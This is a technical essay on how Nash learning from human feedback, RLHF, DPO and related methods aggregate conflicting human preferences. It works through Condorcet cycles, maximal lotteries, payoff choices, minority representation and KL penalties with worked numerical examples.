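The theorem doesn't establish how often a mixture is needed. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) solves the game for samples of 64 responses to the same prompt, using a trained preference model in place of labelers. In 73.8 percent of the samples, the response with the highest average vote share beat all the others, so the solution was that single response. If the 64 responses were ranked at random, a winner would exist about 32 percent of the time with three labelers and about 13 percent with a very large panel. The model's preferences were far from random, although one preference model isn't a human panel.

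The theorem is weaker when responses can tie. A single response is then a solution exactly when no rival has a majority against it, and there may be other solutions too. If one labeler prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, then always answering A, always answering B and every mixture of the two are solutions, and the game gives no reason to choose a mixture over a single answer.

### How much probability does each response get?

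In a cycle of three, let a be A's margin over B, b be B's margin over C, and c be C's margin over A, all positive. The policy's expected margin against each response must be zero. Against A and against B, this gives

c π(C) − a π(B) = 0 and a π(A) − b π(C) = 0.

So π(A) : π(B) : π(C) = b : c : a. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the *other two*.

In the example, a = 40, b = 20 and c = 10. The solution is therefore 20/70 A, 10/70 B and 40/70 C, or about 29, 14 and 57 percent. Against an opponent that always answers A, the policy gets

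0.286 × 50% + 0.143 × 30% + 0.571 × 55% = 50%,

and the same calculation gives 50 percent against B and against C.

C gets the most probability because A beats B so heavily. If the policy gave C less often, the opponent could gain an advantage by always answering A, which has a 40-point lead over B. The probabilities reflect what is needed to prevent that advantage, not how many people favor each response, so C gets twice as much probability as A even though 45 of the 100 labelers rank A first.

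Only the relative sizes of the majorities affect the mix. If all three margins are equal, each response gets a probability of one third, whether the votes are 51–49 or 66–34.

A small change in votes can also change the solution sharply. As C's lead over A shrinks toward zero, the solution approaches answering A one-third of the time and C two-thirds of the time. Once A takes the lead, it beats both rivals, and the only solution is to always answer A. If a few labelers change their minds, the probability of answering C can therefore drop from about two-thirds to zero.

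### The same rule in voting theory

Voting theorists knew this solution long before language models. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984, and it is now called a maximal lottery. A lottery here is a probability distribution over the candidates. If M is the table of margins, a lottery π is maximal when

π^T M π′ ≥ 0 for every other lottery π′,

which means that it at least ties with every other lottery in expected margin. Dividing the margins by the number of voters gives 2P(i ≻ j) − 1 for each pair, so the game has the same solutions whether the payoffs are margins or vote shares. A computer can find a maximal lottery efficiently by linear programming.

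Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) that NLHF without a KL penalty yields a maximal lottery, and *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also treats the two as the same object. Fishburn had already shown that a maximal lottery gives a Condorcet winner all the probability whenever one exists. Liu and colleagues compare their theorem with a 2012 result by Duersch and co-authors, who proved that a symmetric zero-sum game has a solution without mixing unless it is a generalized form of rock-paper-scissors. So the link between missing winners and mixing was mostly known. Liu and colleagues combined it with the probability that a winner is missing, for rankings that needn't be uniformly random.

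Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries partly because maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule that meets a version of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, but a rule that uses chance can satisfy a version of them.

But maximal lotteries have a strange defect, in that a response can lose probability when it gains support. The formula for three responses shows how. Suppose the 15 labelers who rank CBA switch to CAB. A's margin over B rises from 40 to 70, and nothing else changes. A's probability then falls from 29 percent to 20, while B gets 10 percent and C gets 70.

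Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, proved that this can happen in NLHF unless the KL penalty is more than fifteen times as strong as the one in the original NLHF experiments. They don't think this is a reason to reject NLHF, but it makes the mixture hard to defend as a faithful summary of what labelers want.

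### Does the payoff have to be the vote share?

There is no obvious reason to use the vote share itself as the payoff. Shi and colleagues studied games whose payoff is Ψ(P(i ≻ j)), for some function Ψ of the vote share, and worked out which functions preserve both parts of the theorem, assuming no ties.

The game selects a winning response whenever one exists if and only if

Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2.

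Losing a contest must give a lower payoff than a tie, and winning must give at least as much as a tie. The payoff function doesn't have to be increasing.

To guarantee mixing when there is no winner, one more condition is necessary and sufficient, provided Ψ is continuous at 1/2:

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.

Under this condition, a policy playing against a copy of itself gets at least Ψ(1/2) on average. Suppose a policy that always gives response i were a solution, and let π′ be the opponent's policy in that equilibrium. Copying π′ would get at least Ψ(1/2), so always giving i must also get at least Ψ(1/2) against π′. But some response beats i, and the opponent could lower the payoff below Ψ(1/2) by switching to it, so this can't be an equilibrium.

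The second condition fails for Ψ(t) = ln t, a natural choice for anyone used to log-probabilities. Suppose equal groups of labelers rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB. In each group, 49 percent put a fourth response, D, above the other three, and 51 percent put it below them. A, B and C form a cycle, with each contest won by two to one, and all three beat D by 51–49. With the vote share as payoff, the solution gives A, B and C a third each. With the logarithm, the only solution is to *always answer D*, the one response that loses to every other. Always D guarantees ln 0.49, or −0.713. Against an opponent that mixes A, B and C equally, each of those three gets only

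(ln 2/3 + ln 1/3 + ln 1/2)/3 = −0.732.

The logarithm penalizes a heavy loss more than it rewards a heavy win, so the policy favors D, which consistently loses by a narrow margin. The construction comes from Shi and colleagues, but the numbers here were chosen to fit actual rankings.

If the second condition holds with equality, the mixture also stays within the Condorcet winning set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it. Both the vote share t and its log-odds, ln(t/(1 − t)), satisfy the equality. If people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between two reward scores, and the game then has the same solution as RLHF without a penalty.

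In the example with 100 labelers, the log-odds payoff gives 28 percent A, 14 percent B and 58 percent C, almost the same as the vote share. A payoff that counts only which response won each contest gives each response a third. That payoff jumps at 1/2, so the result for continuous payoffs doesn't cover it, but Shi and colleagues proved separately that it also leads to mixing.

These conditions matter in practice because the game uses a preference model's estimates, which aren't exact vote shares. Shi and colleagues treat each estimate as a function of the true share. Estimates with the correct majority for every pair are enough to find a winner, but staying within the winning set also requires the estimates for A over B and B over A to sum to one. They point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee this.

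### Why a reward doesn't mix

No reward can match the majority relation if that relation contains a cycle. Under the most permissive definition, a reward matches if the response the majority prefers in each pair has the higher score, by any margin. If there are no ties and no cycles, a matching reward always exists. One response beats all the others and can have the highest score. The remaining responses also have no cycle, so one of them beats the rest and can have the next highest score, and so on down the list.

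Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that people prefer one response to another equal the difference in the two responses' scores, so the log-odds must sum to zero around any loop of responses. Dong and colleagues give the example of a cycle of three responses in which two-thirds of people prefer each response to the next. Each log-odds is ln 2, so the sum is 3 ln 2 instead of zero. Even without a cycle, the log-odds rarely sum to exactly zero.

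For random rankings, Liu and colleagues proved that at least one cycle exists with probability at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n),

where n is the number of *responses*, not labelers. The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive and work for any panel of three or more. For three labelers, splitting the responses into groups of three shows that the chance of no cycle is at most (17/18)^(n/3), with n/3 rounded down, which is about 0.3 percent at 300 responses.

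The bound is much weaker for four labelers. Three responses can't form a cycle in that case, so the proof uses groups of four and counts only profiles with a probability of 1/2,304. The bound needs about 6,400 responses to guarantee even a 50 percent chance of a cycle. The theorem also holds for the Luce model with bounded weights, but its constants then depend on the number of labelers, and the proof's guarantee for each group shrinks exponentially as that number grows.

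As the number of responses grows, the chance of having no cycle falls much faster than the chance of having a winner. With three labelers and 1,000 responses, the chance of no cycle is at most about 5 in a billion, but there is still a winner 8.6 percent of the time. Nearly always when there is a winner, the responses below it contain a cycle. In such cases, no reward can reproduce the whole majority relation, yet NLHF still puts all its probability on the winner. So the fact that no reward can represent the preferences is not, by itself, evidence that NLHF will give diverse answers.

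RLHF without a KL penalty maximizes the average score, the sum of π(y) r(y) over all responses. Whatever scores the reward model learns, moving probability from a lower-scoring response to the highest-scoring one raises this average. The best policy therefore always gives the same response, unless two or more tie for the top score.

### Which response does the reward pick?

The response with the highest Bradley-Terry score isn't necessarily the Condorcet winner. If every pair of responses gets the same number of comparisons and each response can have any score, the fitted model ranks responses by their Borda scores, which are the total votes each response gets in all its pairwise contests.

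Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that a response with more votes gets a higher score. At the best fit, a small change to one response's score can't improve the fit, so the model's predicted vote total for that response equals its actual total. If each response is also counted as splitting the vote evenly with itself, the predicted total is the same increasing function of the score for every response.

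In the example with 100 labelers, the Borda scores are 115 for A, 90 for B and 95 for C. RLHF without a penalty would always answer A, even though 55 labelers prefer C to A.

Choosing the response with the highest Borda score can also miss a Condorcet winner. Liu et al. and Maura-Rivero et al. both use an example with five labelers, two of whom rank three responses ABC and three of whom rank them CAB. A majority ranks C first, so C is the Condorcet winner, and NLHF always answers C. But A has the highest Borda score, with 7 points to 6 for C and 2 for B, because A gets five votes against B and two against C, while C gets three against each.

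There is no cycle here, so some reward could reproduce the majority relation. But the Bradley-Terry fit predicts that 58 percent of labelers prefer A to C, when only 40 percent do. Every labeler prefers A to B, and fitting this preference raises A's score above C's. If B weren't on the list, C would get the higher score.

### What if each comparison has one label?

Three months after the original paper, the same five researchers partially defended RLHF in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a second label for every comparison would double the cost, so developers usually pay for one. They proved that if exactly one person labels each pair, and one response wins all its comparisons, the fitted reward ranks that response first.

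When each pair of responses has one label, a response's Borda score is its number of wins. Among n responses, one that wins every comparison has n − 1 wins, and every other response has fewer. No finite score is high enough for a response that never loses, but any reasonable fit will rank it first.

The proof is correct, but it applies to the winner in the labels, which may not be the response that a majority of the panel prefers. In the five-labeler example, suppose a labeler is drawn at random for each pair, independently of the other pairs. C wins both of its comparisons with probability 3/5 × 3/5 = 36 percent. A wins both of its own with probability 40 percent, because it always beats B. In the remaining 24 percent of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. So C, the panel's actual winner, gets the highest reward less often than A does.

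If the model instead learns from many similar prompts, the single labels average out to roughly the panel's vote shares, so the fit follows Borda scores again and ranks A first.

Xiao and colleagues also propose collecting several labels for each pair and training only on the majority's choice. The reward then ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. A Condorcet winner always ranks first under this rule. In the five-labeler example, this version of RLHF picks C. But when there is no Condorcet winner, the policy still gives one answer unless the top scores tie.

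### Training on pairs without playing the game

The mixing theorem covers only methods that solve the NLHF game or one with a suitable payoff, although people sometimes call any method that learns from pairs of responses "pairwise". It doesn't cover direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of preferred responses relative to the model's starting distribution, but it assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model when it sets the size of the increase.

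Holliday and colleagues give the exact solution for one prompt. If ρ(y) is the starting probability of response y and u(y) is its fitted Bradley-Terry strength, the exponential of its score, then DPO gives it a probability proportional to

ρ(y) × u(y)^(1/β),

where β sets how closely the policy stays to its starting point. This holds when the comparisons connect the responses well enough for every strength to be finite and positive. Every response that starts with positive probability then keeps some, whether or not there is a winner.

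In the five-labeler example, with equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, a common default, DPO answers A about 95 percent of the time and C about 5 percent. C is the winner, so the theorem calls for a single response, and NLHF would always choose C.

The theorem may still not apply to a method that drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. Identity preference optimization (IPO), for example, fits vote shares directly without it. Holliday and colleagues show that when rankings are complete and all pairs are sampled equally often, offline IPO gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times an exponential of its Borda score. As the penalty shrinks, this policy also concentrates on the response with the highest Borda score, even in a cycle.

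For the 100 labelers whose preferences form a cycle, the methods give the following policies. DPO again starts from equal probabilities and uses β = 0.1.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF, vote share as payoff | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| NLHF, log-odds as payoff | 28% | 14% | 58% |
| NLHF, only who wins each contest | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| RLHF without a KL penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DPO | 91% | 3% | 6% |

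The DPO-trained model still gives all three answers, but only because β keeps it near its starting point. With β = 0.01, it would answer A almost every time.

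## Whose preferences does the mixture keep?

A language model's answers to a prompt can be diverse in at least three senses. The model can give more than one response, express more than one viewpoint, or express each viewpoint about as often as people hold it. When there is no Condorcet winning response, the equilibrium theorem guarantees only that an NLHF policy gives more than one response.

The policy can give very different probabilities to two responses that equally many labelers rank first. Suppose 49 of 100 labelers rank three responses ABC, 49 rank them CAB, and 2 rank them BCA. A beats B by 98 votes to 2, B beats C by 51 to 49, and C beats A by 51 to 49, so there is no Condorcet winner. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The policy therefore gives C 96 percent of the time and A and B 2 percent each, although 49 labelers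 rank A first and 49 rank C first.

*Probabilities within optimal strategies for tournament games* proves that no option gets more than one-third of the probability when there is no Condorcet winner. But the theorem applies to a game that counts only which option wins each pairwise contest. NLHF uses the vote shares, so its policy can be mixed and still put nearly all its probability on one response.

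### Which responses can be in the mixture?

The Condorcet winning set, which voting theorists call the Smith set, is the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response. Otherwise, assuming no ties, it contains at least three responses, and some cycle passes through all of them. Liu and colleagues prove that the remaining responses divide in the same way, so every list of responses has a unique sequence of layers. Each layer is a single response or a cycle, and every response in a higher layer beats every response in a lower one.

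An NLHF solution uses only the top layer. Suppose a policy sometimes gives a response from outside the winning set, and let the opponent give only responses from the set, in the same relative proportions as the policy does. (If the policy never gives a response from the set, the opponent can choose any of them.) When the policy's response is from the set, it gets half the vote on average, because the opponent draws from the same distribution, and when its response is from outside, it gets less than half. The policy's overall average is therefore below one half, so it isn't a solution.

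The solution uses every member of a three-member winning set but may leave out one member of a four-member set. Liu and colleagues give an example that three labelers can produce by ranking four responses ABCD, BDCA and CDAB. Each entry in the table is the share of labelers who prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 2/3 |
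| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| D | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so all four are in the winning set. But the only solution is a policy that answers A, B and C a third of the time each and never answers D. D gets 2/3 of the vote against A and 1/3 against B or C, so it averages 4/9 against this policy. The policy excludes D even though D beats A and gets the same total number of votes as A across all their contests. Liu and colleagues point to this example as a reason to look for better methods.

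Two further restrictions follow from the definition of the game. Every response in a mixture has to beat at least one other response in it, because its expected margin against the mixture is zero, and that margin would be negative if it lost to all the others. The mixture also never includes a response if there is a single alternative that every labeler prefers to it. If it did, the alternative would do at least as well as that response against every opponent and better against some in the mixture, so the alternative's expected margin would be positive, which a solution doesn't allow.

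### How many responses does it use?

With many random responses, the winning set excludes almost nothing. If every contest is an independent coin toss, the probability that one cycle passes through all the responses approaches one as responses are added. Liu and colleagues cite this result as evidence of NLHF's potential to "preserve preferences for every single response". Fey showed in *Choosing from a Large Tournament* that two stricter ways of choosing the best alternatives also exclude nothing in this setting. Saile and Suksompong (2018) found in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* that the winning set still rarely excludes anything when the odds differ from contest to contest.

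Majority contests between ranked responses aren't independent. For random rankings, Liu and colleagues offer only conjectures about the size of the winning set. They expect it to contain all n responses with probability approaching one, and fewer than n with probability of order n^(1−m/l), where l is again m/2 rounded up. They also conjecture that it has exactly k members, for any fixed k of at least three, with probability of order n^(k(1−m/l)). The scaling argument for a single winner suggests the same exponent, since all k members would have to rank about as high as a winner.

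They write that, as far as they know, nobody has investigated these probabilities, but Bell (1981) addressed part of the question in *A Random Voting Graph Almost Surely has a Hamiltonian Cycle*. According to Fey, Bell used a normal approximation to the votes to show that the winning set almost surely contains every response when voters rank at random. That approximation suits a large electorate, so the result may not cover a small fixed panel. With three labelers, the probability that the set contains every response certainly approaches one slowly. Reversing every ranking turns a winner into a response that loses to all others, so such a loser is as likely as a winner. Among 100 random responses, there is one 26 percent of the time, and the winning set then excludes it.

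The mixture can be much smaller than the winning set. *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments* cites a 1995 result by Fisher and Reeves, who found that the mixture uses about half the alternatives when contests are independent coin tosses and margins of victory are ignored. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, extended this to games with margins. He proved that, with n responses, every group containing an odd number of them has the same probability, 1/2^(n−1), of making up the mixture, so the mixture contains exactly n/2 responses on average.

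Brandl's theorem assumes that reversing every result between any group of responses and the rest gives an equally likely set of results. Under this assumption, a Condorcet winner is as likely as it would be if independent coin tosses decided the results. Random rankings produce a winner far more often, so they don't satisfy the assumption, and the estimate of one half doesn't apply to them.

In simulations for *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2022) found that maximal lotteries often don't randomize at all. Under assumptions they call reasonable, the lotteries use fewer than 4 alternatives on average when there are up to 21 to choose from, whereas Brandl's theorem would give 10.5 for 21 alternatives. Lotteries based on vote margins, like those of NLHF, also spread their probability significantly less than lotteries based only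 on who wins. The simulations draw votes from impartial anonymous culture, which makes voters slightly more likely to share a ranking than the random ranking model does. With 21 alternatives the difference is negligible, because there are about 5 × 10¹⁹ rankings and even 501 voters will almost never share one.

For a small panel, the rule about unanimous preferences limits the mixture however many responses there are. The following bound is a derivation, not a published theorem about NLHF. List the responses in the first labeler's order. The i-th can be in the mixture only if none of the responses before it is above it in both of the other labelers' rankings. Two random rankings of i responses leave 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i of them without such a rival on average, so the i-th has a chance of that number divided by i. Adding these chances gives the expected number of responses that could be in the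 mixture:

(H² + G)/2, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and G = 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n².

With three labelers, this limit is 14 responses out of 100, 29 out of 1,000 and 49 out of 10,000, though the actual mixture may be far smaller. With five labelers the limit is looser, at 44 out of 100 and 157 out of 1,000, and with large panels it excludes almost no responses. But for any fixed panel the limit grows only like a power of ln n, so as random responses are added, the share that the policy uses goes to zero, even though a Condorcet winner also becomes rare.

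### A minority of 50 out of 101

The number of responses in the mixture doesn't show whose views they express. Suppose 101 labelers judge answers to the question about a job abroad. Position A is to take the job and position B is to stay. The model can word each position in many ways. Fifty-one labelers prefer every wording of A to every wording of B, and the other 50 have the opposite preference.

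Every A response beats every B response by 51 votes to 50. The winning set therefore contains only wordings of A, and an NLHF policy never recommends staying. Better wordings of B can't change this as long as the 51 labelers prefer every wording of A to every wording of B.

The policy always gives the wording of A that beats all the others, if there is one, and otherwise mixes only among wordings of A. The 50 labelers who favor B influence the answer only by voting on which wording of A is better. If everyone ranks 100 wordings of A at random, a large panel has a winning response only about 9 percent of the time. The policy would then be mixed about nine times out of ten, as the theorem predicts, but every response would still recommend A.

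If a minority preference means a position that fewer than half of the labelers hold, this case contradicts the claim in Liu and colleagues' abstract that NLHF preserves minority preferences. It doesn't affect their theorem, which is about the number of responses.

A minority position can stay in the mixture if opinions are less neatly divided. Some labelers may care more about how an answer is written than about what it recommends, so that a good wording of B beats a clumsy wording of A. If that clumsy wording beats something else in the winning set, both positions could end up in the mixture. But each response in the mixture has to win a majority against another one in it, so a position that loses every such comparison is left out, whether 5 percent or 49 percent of people hold it.

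### What paraphrases do to the result

The theorem about missing winners depends on the number of responses, which a language model can increase almost endlessly by rewording the same answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that sampled responses tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, with those in each cluster differing in phrasing, order or length. Comparisons within a cluster provide little information about what people want.

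Suppose five positions each have 200 wordings, which gives 1,000 responses. Three labelers rank the positions at random. Each labeler keeps the wordings of each position together and ranks them at random within that position. A winning response exists only if one position beats the other four and one of its wordings beats the other 199. From the earlier figures for three labelers, these probabilities are 0.840 and about 0.187, so the probability of a winning response is their product, about 0.157.

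So the policy is mixed 84 percent of the time. It expresses more than one position only when no position beats all the others, which happens 16 percent of the time. In about four-fifths of the mixed cases, it varies only the wording of a single position. Adding more paraphrases would push the share of mixed policies toward 100 percent, but the policy would still express more than one position only 16 percent of the time.

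One advantage of NLHF is that adding reworded copies of an answer can't increase its total probability. An exact copy of A ties with A and has the same margins against everything else, so the policy gets the same vote against every opponent however it divides A's probability between the two. A and its copy together therefore get the probability A would have had alone. The same holds for inexact copies if every labeler ranks them next to each other. Each position then has the same total probability as it would if the positions were the responses.

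Reward models lack this protection. In the earlier example with five labelers, everyone ranks B directly below A, so B could be a slightly worse paraphrase of A. Adding B to the list raises A's fitted reward above C's, while NLHF selects C with or without B.

This invariance keeps the number of paraphrases from favoring one position over another, but it doesn't make a count of distinct responses any more meaningful. It also can't help a losing position, so ten thousand wordings of B would get no more probability than one. Exact copies also violate the assumption of no ties. If a winning response has an exact copy, neither beats the other, so strictly speaking there is no winner, though a policy that always gives one of them is still a solution.

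### The case for the mixture

The mixture is defensible even if it isn't proportional, because no other policy can get more than half the vote against it on average. This is a reasonable requirement for a model that has to serve people who disagree, and no single response meets it when there is no Condorcet winner.

When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the majority relation gives no reason to favor any of them. A developer who wants a single answer has to use another criterion, such as brevity, or leave the choice to an accident of training. NLHF gives each response a probability of one third. With unequal margins the probabilities are less even, as in the policy that answers C 96 percent of the time, but the margins determine them, so the developer doesn't have to pick a winner.

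Halpern and colleagues also write that Nash learning achieves "optimal welfare guarantees", where welfare means the average benefit to users. Comparisons show which answer people prefer but give limited information about how strongly they prefer it, so any method that relies on them can achieve less welfare than a better-informed method would. A welfare guarantee limits this loss in the worst case, and an optimal guarantee is the best that any method can offer with the same kind of data.

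A model can achieve high average welfare while ignoring a minority. In the example with 101 labelers, suppose each person gets a benefit of 1 from advice that matches their position and 0 from other advice. Always recommending A gives an average benefit of 51/101, or 0.505. Recommending A and B in proportion to their support gives (51² + 50²)/101², or 0.50005. Always recommending A is slightly better on average, but all of the benefit goes to the same 51 people. If the other 50 people cared twice as much about the answer, always recommending B would give a higher average benefit than always recommending A, but everyone's rankings would be the same.

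NLHF aims for an answer that a majority won't reject in favor of another. It doesn't aim for proportional representation, so it would be hard to call this a failure on the method's own terms.

### Can another payoff match people's preferences?

Preference matching is a stricter standard than mixing. Shi and colleagues take it from earlier work by Xiao and co-authors, who argued that if 51 percent of labelers prefer one of two responses, a model shouldn't disregard the other 49 percent. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores r, the preference-matching policy is

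π*(y) = e^r(y) / (sum of e^r over all responses).

With two responses, it returns one 51 percent of the time and the other 49 percent. With more, it returns each response as often as Luce labelers would rank it first. NLHF and RLHF without a penalty both always return the highest-scoring response.

Shi and colleagues asked whether a different payoff could make the game produce π*. They considered payoffs that equal a constant C when both policies give the same response, and f(π*(i)/π*(j)) for some smooth function f when the policy gives i and the opponent gives a different response j. Neither C nor f may depend on the target π* or on the number of responses. These conditions reflect what developers can learn from comparisons, since under the Bradley-Terry model the vote between two responses depends only on the ratio π*(i)/π*(j). They proved that no such payoff makes π* the game's only solution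 for every possible target.

The reason is that the opponent has to be indifferent. If π* is the only solution and gives every response some probability, the expected payoff must be the same whichever response j the opponent gives. This has to remain true when the target shifts a little probability between two other responses, which leaves only functions of the form f(x) = c₁ ln x + c₂/x + c₃. The expected payoff against j is then

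−c₁ ln π*(j) + [C − c₃ + (n − 1)c₂] π*(j) + terms that are the same for every j.

This is the same for every j only if c₁ and the bracket are both zero. The constants can't change with n, so the bracket is zero for every n only if c₂ = 0 and C = c₃. All payoffs are then equal, so every policy is a solution and π* is not unique.

The impossibility result no longer holds if the payoff may depend on n, the number of possible responses. For example, the payoff can be n − 1 when the two responses are the same and −π*(j)/π*(i) when they differ. But this payoff rewards a policy for giving the same response as its opponent, which has little to do with being preferred, and computing it requires n, which nobody knows for a language model.

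The theorem doesn't rule out other ways to reach the target. Xiao and co-authors proposed preference-matching RLHF, which changes the RLHF objective slightly. A penalty can help because RLHF with a KL penalty of strength τ gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/τ). With equal starting probabilities and τ = 1, this distribution is exactly π*.

However, preference matching is vulnerable to paraphrases in a way that NLHF isn't. Suppose that, in the example with 101 labelers, wordings of the same position are evenly matched. The votes then fit the Bradley-Terry model, with weight 51 for each wording of A and 50 for each wording of B. The matching policy recommends A about 90 percent of the time if there are 90 wordings of A and 10 of B, but only about 10 percent of the time if those counts are swapped. It matches preferences between responses, but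 how often it expresses each position depends mostly on that position's number of wordings.

Pairwise vote shares may not contain the information needed for proportional representation. If half of the population ranks three responses ABC and half ranks them CBA, every pairwise contest is a 50–50 split. The same is true if people divide equally over all six rankings. Nobody in the first population ranks B first, while a third of the second population does, but a method that uses only the vote shares must treat the two populations alike.

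This ambiguity also affects pairwise-calibrated reward ensembles. These replace the single reward with several, chosen so that for each pair of responses, the share of rewards that favor one matches the share of people who do. In the example with 101 labelers, 51 rewards that favor A and 50 that favor B would be calibrated, and a developer could train a policy on each to keep both positions. But for the evenly split populations, an ensemble can be equally well calibrated whether none of its rewards rank B first or a third of them do.

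### Giving people several answers

A model that gives one answer can't satisfy both the 51 and the 50. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* considers models that give k answers, from which each person chooses a favorite. The goal is for as many people as possible to like at least one of the k answers at least as much as a rival model's single response, whatever that response is.

The best share a method can guarantee in general is k/(k + 1), which is two-thirds for two answers and 90 percent for nine. No method can do better when people rank a very large number of responses at random, because the rival's response is then as likely to be a person's favorite as any of the k answers, so it wins with probability 1/(k + 1).

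Drawing k answers from an NLHF policy can fall far short of this. In the example with 101 labelers, every draw is a wording of A. If a rival offers any wording of B, 50 labelers prefer it to all k answers, so the guarantee stays at 50.5 percent however large k is. The paper proves that for any small ε, there are preferences for which no number of draws from the NLHF policy guarantees more than 1/2 + ε.

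To reach the best rate, it replaces the two-player game with a game for k + 1 players, each of whom submits one response and wants it to be the person's favorite among all k + 1. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy. By symmetry, each player then wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1), and no player could do better by switching to another response. So k draws from this policy satisfy at least k/(k + 1) of people against any rival response.

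For two opposing positions, this equilibrium has a simple form. The calculation that follows is a derivation, not a result from the paper. Suppose a share a of people hold position A and a smaller share b hold B. Everyone prefers any wording of their own position, both positions have a great many wordings, and people rank those wordings at random. If the policy gives B with probability x, the two positions are equally good choices for a player when

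a(1 + x + … + x^(k−1)) = b(1 + (1−x) + … + (1−x)^(k−1)).

With k = 1, this becomes a = b, which is false, so the policy always gives A, as NLHF does. For larger k, the policy gives the minority position the following probabilities.

| People who hold B | 1 answer (NLHF) | 2 answers | 4 answers | 9 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | 0% | 48.5% | 49.3% | 49.5% |
| 40% | 0% | 20% | 36% | 40% |
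| 30% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 29% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

The policy includes B once more than 1/(k + 1) of people hold it, and B's probability approaches its share of the population as k grows. With only two answers, the 50 labelers who got nothing from NLHF get almost half the probability.

This representation has drawbacks. If a person sees only one answer from a policy designed to give k answers, the guarantee drops to 1/(k + 1), compared with one half for NLHF. Training is also harder, because there is no general proof that models trained against copies of themselves will reach the equilibrium when k is greater than one. Finally, either the user or another model that predicts the user's preference has to choose among the answers.

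## Do trained models show this diversity in practice?

The clearest case of a language model learning the mixture the theorem predicts is a small experiment in which the model names one of three colors. Larger experiments with pairwise training mostly measure how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers, which doesn't show how varied the answers are. The theorem applies to training with no KL penalty that reaches the exact equilibrium, uses true vote shares and treats each prompt separately. Actual training usually differs on most of these points, and a KL penalty alone makes both RLHF and NLHF give mixed answers.

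### What the penalty keeps in RLHF

For one prompt, RLHF with a KL penalty of strength τ maximizes

sum of π(y) r(y) − τ × sum of π(y) ln(π(y)/ρ(y)),

where r(y) is the reward for response y and ρ(y) is its probability before training. The solution is

q(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes τ ln Z minus τ times the KL divergence of π from q. That divergence is zero when π equals q and positive otherwise, so q is the best policy.

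With two responses, the odds are

π(A)/π(B) = ρ(A)/ρ(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/τ).

Suppose 51 percent of labelers prefer A and the reward model captures this exactly. A's score is then higher by ln(51/49), or 0.04. The table shows how often the trained model answers A.

| Penalty τ | Equal starting probabilities | Start at 10% A, 90% B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 86% |
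| None | 100% | 100% |

Penalized RLHF keeps both answers in use if the penalty is strong, but if it is weak, the answer that a tiny majority prefers gets nearly all the probability. Even then, any response that had positive probability before training keeps some of it, so penalized RLHF always produces a mixed strategy, whether or not there is a Condorcet winner.

A strong penalty preserves the starting model's diversity, which may not match what labelers want. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a pretrained model to a random dictatorship, a voting rule that picks one person at random and adopts that person's first choice. The voters in this comparison are the people who wrote the training text, and those who wrote more have more influence.

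### The same penalty in NLHF

In practice NLHF has a KL penalty too. Each side of the game pays for moving away from the starting model, so the payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, ρ) + τ KL(π′, ρ).

This game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both sides use the same policy. Against a fixed opponent, finding the best policy is the same problem as RLHF, with each response's vote share against the opponent as its reward. The equilibrium therefore satisfies

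π(y) proportional to ρ(y) e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

Penalized NLHF also gives every response some probability, so varied answers from a trained model are not evidence that there was no Condorcet winner. A comparison of the two methods has to use equal penalties, and using the same τ for both doesn't make the penalties equal.

If a share p of labelers prefers A to B, A's payoff in the two-response NLHF game exceeds B's by p − 1/2, whatever the policy. In RLHF, A's score exceeds B's by ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about four times as large a gap when p is close to one half. For such close splits, NLHF with penalty τ gives about the same policy as RLHF with penalty 4τ. With a 51–49 split, equal starting probabilities and τ = 0.01 for both methods, the NLHF policy answers A 73 percent of the time and the RLHF policy 98 percent.

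A is the Condorcet winner here, and neither method would mix responses without a penalty. An experimenter who used τ = 0.01 for both methods would still find NLHF more diverse, for a reason unrelated to the absence of a Condorcet winner. This follows from the two formulas and isn't a published result. A fairer comparison would match how far the two trained models have moved from the starting model.

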